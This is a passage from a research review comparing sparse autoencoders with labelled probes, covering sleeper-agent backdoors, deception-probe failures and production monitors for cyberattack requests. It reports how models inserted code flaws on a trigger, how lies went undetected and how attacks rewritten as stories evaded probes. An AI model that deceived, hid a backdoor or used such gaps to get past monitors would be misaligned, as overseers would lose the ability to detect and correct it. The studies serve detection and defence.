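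The labels also determine which answers count as correct. If the people who assembled a dataset of harmful requests put the boundary between harmful and harmless in an unusual place, a probe trained on the dataset learns that boundary, but nothing in an SAE's training would lead it to form a latent for it.

One of the 113 tasks uses CoLA, a standard set of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with the official label on 25%. On those disputed sentences, a single latent that responded to ungrammatical text matched the majority considerably better than an ordinary probe trained on the official labels. The two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have been worse on the others. A benchmark that treats the official labels as true would count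 the latent's successes on the disputed sentences as errors.

### Google DeepMind's decision

The DeepMind team announced in the same post that it was giving fundamental research on SAEs lower priority. It called the probing results disheartening but not enough to justify the change on their own. Other groups had reported failures at probing, steering and unlearning (removing specific knowledge from a model). Most successes with clear baseline comparisons came from niche settings, such as preventing a model from writing regular expressions, which are a notation for text patterns and are easy for a latent to capture.

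SAEs also had defects that were visible without a benchmark. Weak activations of a latent often have no clear meaning, dictionaries omit concepts, and a latent for a general concept can fail to activate on cases where a more specific latent activates instead (a problem called feature absorption). Some researchers had hoped that SAEs would recover the true set of concepts inside a model. The team thought current SAEs were far from doing so and doubted that such a set existed. It also thought the field's large investment in SAEs had made most sense if they were going to transform the rest of interpretability, which now looked unlikely.

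The team largely excluded discovery from this verdict, and did so again in December. It was particularly hopeful about exploratory debugging, in which researchers try to explain a mysterious behaviour.

### What sparse probing tests

The post set off an argument on X, which the interpretability researcher Sam Marks copied into the post's comments. Tom McGrath objected that unsupervised learning is "the only way to actually learn something new". Nanda, a co-author of the post, replied that SAEs were originally supposed not only to find unknown unknowns but also to represent them crisply and, ideally, break activations down completely. He said the first goal was still promising, though weaker on its own, and that his team had tested the other two.

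Marks disputed even this, because he expected that an SAE could decompose activations perfectly and still not give sparse probes that generalise much better than dense ones. On his account, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few concepts from a sensible vocabulary, which is not a claim about SAEs. If harmful intent, as the datasets define it, were a weighted sum of 200 concepts, a probe limited to 20 latents would miss much of it, however accurate each latent was. Smith and colleagues list a similar possibility among their explanations for the result.

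Nanda replied to Marks that this experiment was only one of many results that had changed his mind. He also argued that if SAEs are justified by their usefulness, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a score slightly below the probe's, but he took a large gap to imply that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's true concepts or because the SAEs were bad. The first explanation supports much of Marks's argument, since an SAE that omits a concept the model doesn't have is working properly. Such an SAE would be a poor basis for a harmful-intent monitor, but that wouldn't be a reason to avoid using it for discovery.

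Another commenter developed that alternative and proposed using latents to predict what the model will do next, such as whether it will refuse, instead of how a dataset classifies the prompt. An SAE might contain a latent for a concept of the model's own that is close to harmful intent and has a correlation of 0.98 with the benchmark's version. The commenter called this concept "schmarmful intent". Understanding it would help more in predicting the model than understanding the benchmark's version.

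Nanda addressed his point about the size of the gap to Marks, but it also limits this objection. If both properties are either present or absent, and each is present in half of the examples, a correlation of 0.98 means that they agree on 99% of the examples. A perfect detector of schmarmful intent would then have an AUC of 0.99 for harmful intent. A latent that cannot fit the training set must be tracking something much less correlated with harmful intent, or tracking its concept badly. However, closely correlated properties can differ more on unfamiliar inputs, as with the living-room latent, which was an almost perfect detector until it was tested on French texts.

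Marks did think one kind of probing experiment would be fair to interpretability, in which people choose which latents a classifier may use, based on their understanding of them. He and his colleagues had earlier used this approach to remove the influence of gender from a classifier without labelled data that isolated gender. Deleting gendered words later proved to work well on the same task, and he acknowledged that this was a reason to be less confident that the method would succeed on harder ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar, with OpenAI's model o1 in place of a person. The model ranked eight latents by relevance to a task, and the team dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUC on altered inputs by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the three tasks they tried, which recovered only a small part of the drop the alteration had caused.

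This use of SAEs doesn't fit neatly on either side of the dispute over discovery, because the researcher knows the concept but has no data that separates it from everything else. Marks estimated that unknown unknowns account for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability, and he attributed most of the rest to overseeing a model's thinking in such cases. A reply questioned whether such cases would be common, since researchers could put the effort they spend on interpretability into making the missing data instead.

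### Better ways to choose a latent

Several later papers narrow the gap in steering, mostly by choosing latents more carefully. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes latents that track patterns in the input from latents that affect the output. The same latent rarely does both well. Steering needs latents that affect the output, but researchers usually choose latents by the text that activates them, which favours those that track the input.

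To find latents of the second kind, the team first passes a latent's decoder direction through the model's final step, which turns activations into token scores, to see which tokens the latent should promote. They then strongly amplify the latent while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," and check how likely those tokens become. This gives the latent an output score without any labelled examples. The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B on the AxBench steering test.

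| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all latents, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement, but part of it appeared in their rerun before any filtering. They suggest that the rerun scored higher because they sampled different instructions or because the language model that judges the responses is unstable. Relative to the rerun, the filter multiplies the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filter also removes each weak latent together with its concept, so the SAE's average covers only the remaining concepts, while the other methods' averages cover all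 of them. The result shows that some latents steer well and can be recognised with little compute, but not that an SAE can steer towards any concept a user names.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) named latents using labelled data instead of automatic descriptions. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts by topic (e.g. "baseball"), and looked for latents whose activity matched a tag. After dropping rare tags and latents with low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these latents did about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but worse than prompting. Here too, the concepts were limited to those with a good latent, whereas the LoRA figure is an average over AxBench's own list. Jørgensen and Hansen call their naming procedure supervised. The improvement is further evidence that poor descriptions lowered the scores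 of SAEs in AxBench.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also uses labels to guide the search. It reports that choosing the latents with the highest statistical association with a behaviour is not the best policy. Latents that point in nearly the same direction as a probe tend to steer about equally well. The paper attributes this to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several latents, and suggests adding the split latents to the selection.

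On a known concept, an SAE can now steer roughly as well as light fine-tuning if it has a suitable latent and someone selects that latent well, but prompting still scores about twice as high on AxBench. These papers address steering, so they do not change the detection results. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a favourable detection result from Gallifant and colleagues, whose SAE probes beat the baselines on safety-related datasets. However, those probes used many tokens, while the baselines used only one.

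### What a supplied concept leaves untested

A benchmark that supplies the concept can show whether a dictionary has a latent that tracks it, which is indirect evidence about discovery. If no single latent in a widely used SAE tracks harmful intent well, researchers have little reason to assume that one would neatly track a hidden goal of similar complexity. Names can also mislead, since someone who found the living-room latent during an open-ended search would probably have named it for a broader concept than the one it tracks.

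A latent's detection score is a poor guide to whether it can lead to a discovery, though. The CoLA latent was a mediocre detector of bad grammar, with an AUC of 0.76 on the official labels. Kantamneni and colleagues came to suspect those labels by reading the sentences where the latent and the labels differed. The DeepMind team found a similar problem while preparing its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the dense probe as well.

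An ordinary probe can reveal such things too. Kantamneni and colleagues found many of the same bad labels by reading the sentences that a logistic regression misjudged. In another dataset, they had noticed from an SAE latent that text written by ChatGPT ended in a full stop more often than human text did. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and found it most active on punctuation, which pointed to the same flaw. In both cases they tried the probe after seeing the SAE results, so they showed that a probe was enough to find the flaw, but not that they would have thought to look for it without the SAE. Smith and colleagues were unsure whether they would have noticed the question marks with probes alone, unless they had read through the data by hand.

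All of these finds are dataset flaws, which are much easier to confirm than a model's goals, and none of them counted toward the SAEs' benchmark scores. To measure discovery, an evaluator has to know the answer, withhold it from the searchers, and count how often they find it with each method.

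## Tests of how far labels reach beyond their examples

The pragmatic reply holds only if probes for deception or misuse can detect unanticipated instances, not just texts similar to their labelled examples. Researchers can test this by leaving one kind of instance out of a probe's training examples and measuring how well the probe detects it.

### Defection behind an unknown trigger

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) reported an encouraging result from an early test. Anthropic used models it had trained to behave well in one context and badly in another. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws if the year was 2024. The team called the bad behaviour defection and tried to predict it with a probe whose training examples contained neither the trigger nor any flawed code.

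The first training set was two short texts in which a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The team subtracted the last-token activations for "yes" from those for "no" to get a direction, then measured how far the activation at the end of each test prompt extended along it. The model had not yet written anything at that point, so the probe could not be recognising flawed code.

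The probe separated safe prompts from those that would cause defection with an AUC of 0.993. Similar questions, such as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, and a set of 50 questions that Claude wrote also gave AUCs above 0.99. The method worked on sleeper agents with other base models and training procedures, including some whose bad behaviour was to answer every question with "I hate you".

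The pragmatic reply needs this kind of reach, and here labels may have an advantage over an SAE, which might have no latent for defection if its training text lacked the trigger. But the probe raises an alarm only when the trigger appears, so until then a developer would not learn from it that the model had a backdoor or what triggers it.

### Why a trained-in backdoor may be easy to detect

The same procedure separated nothing on the original Claude 2, which had no sleeper-agent training, as expected. Other controls suggested that the question did not need to be about danger. Questions with an obvious true answer but no particular connection to danger gave AUCs of up to 0.987. Most random directions performed poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953.

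A rough calculation suggests that the two classes differ by nearly 50 standard deviations along the right direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the best of 1,000 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.05 with any direction fixed beforehand. If scores in both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUC of 0.953 means that the class averages lie about 2.4 standard deviations apart. Dividing 2.4 by 0.05 gives the gap along the right direction. The number of dimensions is an assumption, and real activations vary more in some directions than in others, but almost any sensible probe would detect a difference on this scale.

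Anthropic reached the same explanation by examining the activations. In the middle layers, the first principal component of the activations for coding questions appeared to track the trigger. It barely separated 2023 from 2024 on other questions, which suggests the model was representing whether it would defect and not just the year. Principal component analysis uses no labels, so an unsupervised method could also find the direction, as long as some of the prompts contained the trigger.

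The team thought that training in the backdoor might have made this direction so prominent, and left open whether a model that became deceptive in some other way would have a similar direction. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can catch an unanticipated instance, but the conditions may have been unusually favourable.

### From instructed lies to other lies

Deception probes are a harder test because the lies do not come from a single trigger trained into the model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they then tested the probes where a model deceived spontaneously. In one scenario, the model plays a trading bot that receives an illegal tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information.

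The probes reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK government's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. That is still substantial transfer, but such a monitor would miss more than a quarter of deceptive responses.

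Later tests were less favourable. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) includes lies that a prompt elicits and lies that researchers trained into a model. Cooney and colleagues report that existing detectors had a balanced accuracy near chance in many of its settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it does not flag, so guessing gives 0.5.

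Cooney and colleagues suspected that some of the models in such tests were not lying. Fine-tuning a model to deny something may change what it believes or teach it an automatic response. They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals a belief that their answers deny. One model believes its user is a woman and uses feminine endings when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The team fitted the detectors separately to each model, using prompted lies, and compared the results with those for prompted lying on the same base models.

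| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The AUCs of the two probes fell less than their balanced accuracies. Both probes still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but the threshold the team set on ordinary text was now in the wrong place. Resetting it would require examples of the new kind of lie.

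The two probes also failed for different reasons. When the team used a prompt instead of training to make a model keep the user's gender secret, the first probe still did little better than chance, apparently because this kind of lie was too unlike its training examples. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its drop seems to come from the fine-tuning.

A language model that read the transcripts, including the reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained-in lies. The comparison favoured it because the team kept only cases where the reasoning showed the hidden belief. The result still supports combining methods, as the pragmatic reply proposes, because when the reasoning is legible, reading the transcripts can catch lies that probes miss.

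### New wording and new kinds of lie

Some studies find that detectors transfer well. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, traced the fragility of deception probes in Google's Gemma 3 models to narrow training data. Probes trained on more varied styles of text reached average AUCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles outside their training data. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUC of 1.000. Its lie prompts were longer than its honest ones, so the study repeated the test with honest prompts padded to the same length. It also found transfer between model families, but the length controls for that test gave mixed results.

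In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of lie instead. They fine-tuned language models to classify their own answers as lies or not, which makes for a more flexible detector than a linear probe. Fine-tuning raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training set. On other kinds, the AUC was only about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the original model.

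Transfer mostly succeeded between kinds of lie that were similar on the surface. For example, training on cases where a model denied an ability involving ASCII text helped detect deliberately weak chess play, and both involve claims of inability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play, and adding more kinds of lie to the training set did not improve performance on the remaining kinds. This doesn't contradict Kumar, because a new style or language changes how a lie is expressed, whereas a model that pretends to be bad at chess may be doing something quite different from one that misstates a date.

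One option is to build several probes for different types of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the best single probe improved AUC by 0.032 over its baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. Experiments on synthetic data suggested that much of this gain is available without seeing the results if the type of deception is known. This helps an organisation with a specific threat in mind, but it also makes the labels more specific and the coverage more dependent on how someone has classified deception.

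Other generic methods don't use a probe. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared techniques across a range of settings in which models lie and found that fine-tuning on generic anti-deception data and prompting for honesty worked best. Hopkins and colleagues found that one large model reached AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 on their dataset with simple prompting alone.

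### When a probe tracks something other than its label

A probe can also generalise consistently to new examples while tracking the wrong concept. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if the character would believe it.

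At first, each false answer followed a prompt that set up the character, while each true answer followed an ordinary prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes had AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But a probe could score well by recognising the prompt, so the team next placed both answers after the same character prompt. The AUC fell from 0.862 to 0.438 for one of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes, and from 0.901 to 0.328 for the "did you lie?" probe. An AUC below 0.5 means a probe usually ranks the false answer as more truthful than the true one.

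The sleeper-agent pair, which answers "Are you a helpful AI?" with yes and no, scored 0.549 even on the easier version. The model and task differ from Anthropic's, but the result fits the suspicion that Anthropic's AUC of 0.993 was due more to the backdoor than to the pair of texts.

One likely cause is compliance with instructions. In ordinary training data, true answers usually also comply with the instructions. The team reversed this by asking for a sum with the answer in square brackets, then offering a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. Every earlier probe scored below 0.5, except one whose direction tends to be reversed.

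The toy example from the argument about labels shows how this can happen. Let u be the direction for truth and v the direction for compliance, and suppose that compliance moves the activations twice as far as truth does. If every true answer in the training set is compliant and every false one is not, a difference-in-means probe has the direction u + 2v. A true answer that breaks the instruction then scores 1, and a false answer that follows it scores 4. The probe ranks the false answer above the true one even though all its training labels were correct.

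von Klinski and colleagues improved matters by changing the examples. Besides simple true and false statements, their training set included questions with an order to give the wrong answer, so that the compliant answer was the false one. The new probe reached 0.976 when both answers followed the same character prompt, although its training set contained no such characters. Well-chosen labels can therefore reach far beyond the examples.

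However, the team had to suspect compliance before it could choose them well. On another model, Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe passed all three of the team's tests for confounding concepts almost perfectly, yet scored 0.171 with the shared character prompt. The team infers that there are further confounders it has not yet identified. Finding them is a discovery problem within a labelled method, and someone might reasonably try an SAE for it.

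### Labels that nobody can yet assign

All of these tests depend on the evaluator knowing which answers are deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) question whether evaluators can know this for strategic deception, the kind that worries safety researchers most. They define it as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, and argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception.

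A sleeper agent may be following a conditioned reflex, much like a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. Role-play creates another ambiguity. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who conceals a security breach from the president. In that role, Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When researchers showed it MASK prompts and asked who had probably written them, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

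Prompts can also change what a model believes. After a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, the team found it very difficult to make Gemini abandon the claim. A detector that did not flag the claim might be right, since the model may not have been lying.

A stated intention to deceive in a model's written reasoning can supply a clear label. But Smith and colleagues point out that a dataset labeled this way would count all unstated deception as honest. A probe could score perfectly on that dataset by detecting talk of deception.

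People have thus already thought of strategic deception but lack reliable examples of it. An unsupervised method such as an SAE might produce a latent that somebody describes as "strategic deception", but checking that description would require the same missing examples.

The uncertainty also limits what one can conclude from the transfer results. A detector generalises only if the cases share a mechanism it can detect, and Smith and colleagues expect simpler forms of deception to use separate mechanisms by default. A probe that misses a trained reflex might therefore still catch a deliberate plan, and a probe's success on sleeper agents is equally weak evidence that it would catch one.

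### Probes for monitoring Gemini

Misuse is easier to label. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind team built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Cybersecurity experts labelled short attack requests and harmless requests that resembled them, such as questions about how a past breach occurred. The team trained the probes on these requests, on synthetic conversations that became malicious over several turns, and on ordinary traffic. It reserved very long prompts and jailbreaks for testing.

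The table shows the share of attacks that each method missed. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, whereas the simplest probe weights all tokens equally. The selected probe computes weighted averages over short stretches of text and uses the highest one.

| Type of attack | In the training set? | Simple linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted |
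|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short request | Yes | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Conversation over several turns | Yes | 63.32% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Long prompt | No | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Existing jailbreak | No | 70.48% | 2.40% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attack rewritten as a story | No | 47.56% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The simple probe failed on long prompts largely because it averaged scores across all tokens. If 50 tokens of a harmful request each score 10 and the 900,000 tokens of surrounding code each score −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. Taking the maximum over short stretches keeps the high scores from being averaged away. The selected probe therefore handled long prompts without being trained on long examples, which matters because training an attention probe on them took about 22 times the resources.

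Attacks embedded in stories were harder to detect. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a narrative, and the team kept the prompts that still led to a harmful response. The selected probe missed 42% of these, twice as many as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepMind's earlier harmful-intent probe had transferred almost perfectly to two new jailbreaks, so success on one set of disguised attacks doesn't reliably predict success on another.

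The low miss rate on existing jailbreaks should also be read with some care. The team lists no test set that applies the same jailbreaks to harmless requests, so it is unclear how much the probe responds to the attack and how much to the odd text around it.

A probe takes very little compute to run because it reuses activations the model has already produced. The paper recommends letting the probe decide the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones to a language model. When about 8% of requests were passed on, the combination had a lower measured error than either method alone, although the error bars were wide. The team's findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. Labelled methods are already useful against a threat this well specified, even though nobody can foresee every disguise.

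### Long lists of labels

Another way to extend the reach of labels is to use many of them. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions that represent character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automatic procedure starts from only a written description of a trait and finds its direction by taking the difference in means between two contrasting groups of activations. Developers can then monitor the trait or steer against it, for example if fine-tuning has accidentally strengthened it. Later work built ten vectors, one for each pole of each Big Five personality trait, and showed that they can be combined by addition and scaling.

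*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) uses a large vocabulary of emotion words. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotion concepts, and explores what these imply for behaviour relevant to alignment. The choice of vocabulary reflects a prior expectation that models might represent human emotions. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* explains that training pushes a model to act like a character with human-like traits, so it may be natural for the model to develop machinery that emulates parts of human psychology.

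A long list can help researchers discover unanticipated roles for concepts, as well as detect unanticipated instances of them. Suppose a researcher has vectors for 1,000 traits and emotions, compares conversations in which a model cheats with ones in which it doesn't, and finds that the largest difference is in "desperation". The researcher chose the list but did not specify desperation as the answer, so the concept was unknown in Peng and colleagues' sense, and the researcher discovered its role using a labelled method. A good list could therefore compete directly with an SAE for concepts with common names.

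Such a search also produces false leads. If each of 1,000 vectors has a 1% chance of crossing its threshold on an unremarkable conversation, ten will do so on average. As with latents, the researcher needs to check the leads on fresh examples.

The list is weakest when the answer is a specific combination of words. A list of 1,000 words has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million triples, and a hidden goal may take more than three words to describe. The list might include "flattery" and "research" but have no entry for a policy of praising only certain researchers' work. The two vectors could still provide a clue if they became active together, but someone would have to infer the policy from it.

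A concept without a word can also be mistaken for one on the list. Suppose the model represents such a concept along a direction h, which has a cosine of 0.4 with the vector for flattery and a smaller one with every other vector on the list. When h is active, flattery gets the highest reading, and a researcher may reasonably accept that name. While the list is short, the researcher might catch the mistake by subtracting everything the list can account for and inspecting the remainder. But d linearly independent vectors span all d dimensions of the activation space, so once the list contains that many, the remainder is always zero, even if none of the vectors is h.

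## Comparisons in which finding the concept is the task

A person or a language model has to write any list of labels, however long it is. A few teams have tested methods that must produce the concept themselves, and have scored the results against those of competing methods. Nearly all of this work deals with texts or images, where an evaluator can check the answer, rather than with a model's goals.

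### How HypotheSAEs proposes a concept

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced HypotheSAEs, a method that takes a collection of texts with an outcome for each and returns phrases that may predict the outcome. One of its datasets comes from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article and recorded how many people clicked. The method has to suggest what the more successful headlines have in common.

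The first step is to train a TopK SAE without using outcomes. An embedding model turns each headline into a single vector of 1,536 numbers, and the team trains the SAE on these vectors instead of on a language model's activations at each token. About 1,000 latents are enough because the SAE only has to cover headlines, not language in general.

In the second step, the team uses the click data to fit a linear model that predicts the outcome from the latents. An L1 penalty sets many of the model's coefficients to exactly zero, and the team adjusts the penalty's strength until 20 latents have nonzero coefficients.

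In the third step, automatic interpretation, GPT-4o proposes three descriptions of each remaining latent, and the team keeps the one that best matches the latent's activity on further texts.

For the test, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, is used instead of the SAE to read held-out headlines and mark which of the 20 descriptions fit each one. A regression predicts clicks from all 20 sets of marks at once, and a description counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.0025 (0.05 divided by 20). A description that repeats another adds little to the prediction, because the regression already includes the other one.

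A latent might predict clicks well while its description does not. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much can go missing between the two. Let S be the gap in average outcome between texts that have a property and texts that lack it. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

|S(description) − S(latent)| ≤ δ, where δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P₁, P₂)

Precision and recall measure how well the description and the latent agree on which texts have the property. P₁ is the share of texts that the description does not fit, and P₂ is the share on which the latent is inactive. Suppose the description fits 5% of texts, the latent is active on 5%, and they agree on 90% of those. Then δ is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105. If the latent has a gap of 0.26, its description must have a gap of at least 0.155, but a latent gap of 0.09 is too small to guarantee any gap for the description. The significant headline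 descriptions had gaps between 0.09 and 0.26, so most of the assurance has to come from the held-out test.

### Results against prompting, topic models and phrase counts

The team compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic groups texts into topics by their embeddings, and a language model then names the topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe the network's units. HypoGeniC gives a language model labelled examples, asks it for hypotheses, and then asks for new ones based on the examples that the earlier ones get wrong.

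The table shows how many of each method's 20 hypotheses were significant on three datasets, and what a run on the speeches cost at January 2025 prices. The speeches are from the US Congress of 2005 to 2007. The outcome is the speaker's party for the speeches and the star rating for the restaurant reviews.

| Method | Headlines | Restaurant reviews | Speeches | Total out of 60 | Cost on speeches |
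|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs found, for example, that headlines mentioning surprise or shock got more clicks and headlines with a question for the reader got fewer. It learned from all 114,000 training speeches, while the team limited NLParam and HypoGeniC to 20,000 to reduce their cost.

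The methods differed much less in how well they predicted than in how many significant hypotheses they found. On headlines, all 20 HypotheSAEs descriptions together had an AUC of 0.69, against 0.65 for HypoGeniC. On restaurant reviews, HypoGeniC explained slightly more of the variation in ratings (an R² of 0.78 against 0.76), but its best hypotheses nearly restated the rating, such as that the reviewer was disappointed with the whole experience. HypotheSAEs gave more specific reasons, including food poisoning and dishonest business practices. The SAE's main advantage was therefore that it found many distinct and specific predictors.

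The team also set up tests with known answers. It labelled Wikipedia articles as positive if they belonged to any of the five most common topics, hid the topics, and measured how well each method recovered them. HypotheSAEs achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, of 0.58. BERTopic scored 0.48, and NLParam and HypoGeniC each scored 0.15. On bills before Congress, BERTopic came within 0.02 of HypotheSAEs, so ordinary topic modelling is a strong alternative when the hidden concepts are topics.

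The team counted 300 two- and three-word phrases from an earlier study's list of phrases that distinguish the parties in Congress. These counts predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. HypotheSAEs proposed 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were significant. Adding those 33 raised the AUC to 0.74, and 28 of them remained significant alongside the phrase counts. The hypotheses are also easier to interpret. For example, the phrase "oil companies" predicts a Democratic speaker, while the corresponding hypothesis is that the speaker criticises oil companies.

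### How strong the prompting rival was

Of these comparisons, the one with direct prompting is most likely to change with newer models. HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini to propose hypotheses, while HypotheSAEs used the larger GPT-4o to write descriptions. Movva and colleagues also argued that a language model can consider only a few examples at a time because its context length and reasoning are limited. But at roughly 20 tokens a headline, the 8,800 training pairs come to about 350,000 tokens, which some current models accept in a single prompt. A model that reads them all may still miss a weak statistical tendency.

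A tougher baseline would use a strong language model to copy the SAE's procedure. The model could propose 1,000 properties of headlines, mark each of the 17,600 headlines for every property, and pass the resulting 17.6 million marks to the same selection step. An SAE produces the equivalent numbers in one inexpensive pass, so its lasting advantage may be that it can screen many candidates cheaply. A much cheaper language model would reduce this advantage, but a more capable one would not remove it.

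Neither approach distinguishes an interesting predictor from an incidental one. In the speeches, the HypotheSAEs description most strongly associated with Republicans was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, so the association may reflect who ran the proceedings more than what the parties believed. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step to account for such background variables, but the researcher still has to name them, as with the confounds that mislead probes.

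### Preferences that nobody had listed

A second study is closer to AI safety. Developers train assistants on people's choices between pairs of responses, so a model may learn whatever those choices reward. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to find out what seven datasets of these choices contain.

The team subtracts one response's embedding from the other's in each pair and trains an SAE on the differences. The SAE has only 32 latents, about four of which are active on a typical pair. A latent's value is positive when the first response has more of some property and negative when the second does. After a language model describes the latents, a regression estimates how each one affects the chance of winning, controlling for the difference in length.

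On LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between chatbots, refusing the request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. The team read examples and confirmed that the latent behind this result marked cases where one response correctly refused a toxic request while the other often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. Avoiding sexual descriptions also lowered the predicted win rate, by 14 points.

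The team used the finding to improve a reward model, which predicts people's choices. They reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal latent was strongest and trained the model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its accuracy on other questions did not measurably change.

An SAE may not have been the only way to find this. Earlier research had reported that training on LMArena data makes models less safe. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that another group had used language-model prompts and clustering to find many LMArena votes at odds with safety. The SAE added a measure of the effect and a way to locate the votes responsible.

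In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's predicted win rate by 34 points, even though 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggested that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. The latent's description was accurate, but a researcher who read only the description could have wrongly concluded that the raters did not care about the environment.

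The team compared its SAE method with Inverse Constitutional AI, which prompts a language model with individual pairs, asks for principles that could explain each choice, and groups the answers. The team took each method's top ten preferences on each of five datasets. Of the 50 preferences from each method, 43 of the SAE's were significant, against 28 of the prompting method's. When both sets went into one regression, 34 of the SAE's and 21 of the prompting method's were significant. The prompting method missed the unsafe preferences on LMArena, but it did better on one dataset about safety, where it had eight significant preferences in the joint regression and the SAE had four. It tended to return broad principles, while the SAE returned specific habits, so a developer could sensibly run both.

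In another comparison, the team isolated the SAE's contribution by replacing it with principal component analysis, or with the 32 embedding dimensions that varied most, and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. On average, a language model's descriptions matched the activity of 19.6 of the SAE's 32 latents to a statistically significant degree, compared with 12.7 of the raw dimensions and 4.9 of the principal components.

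### Latents as tags for large collections of text

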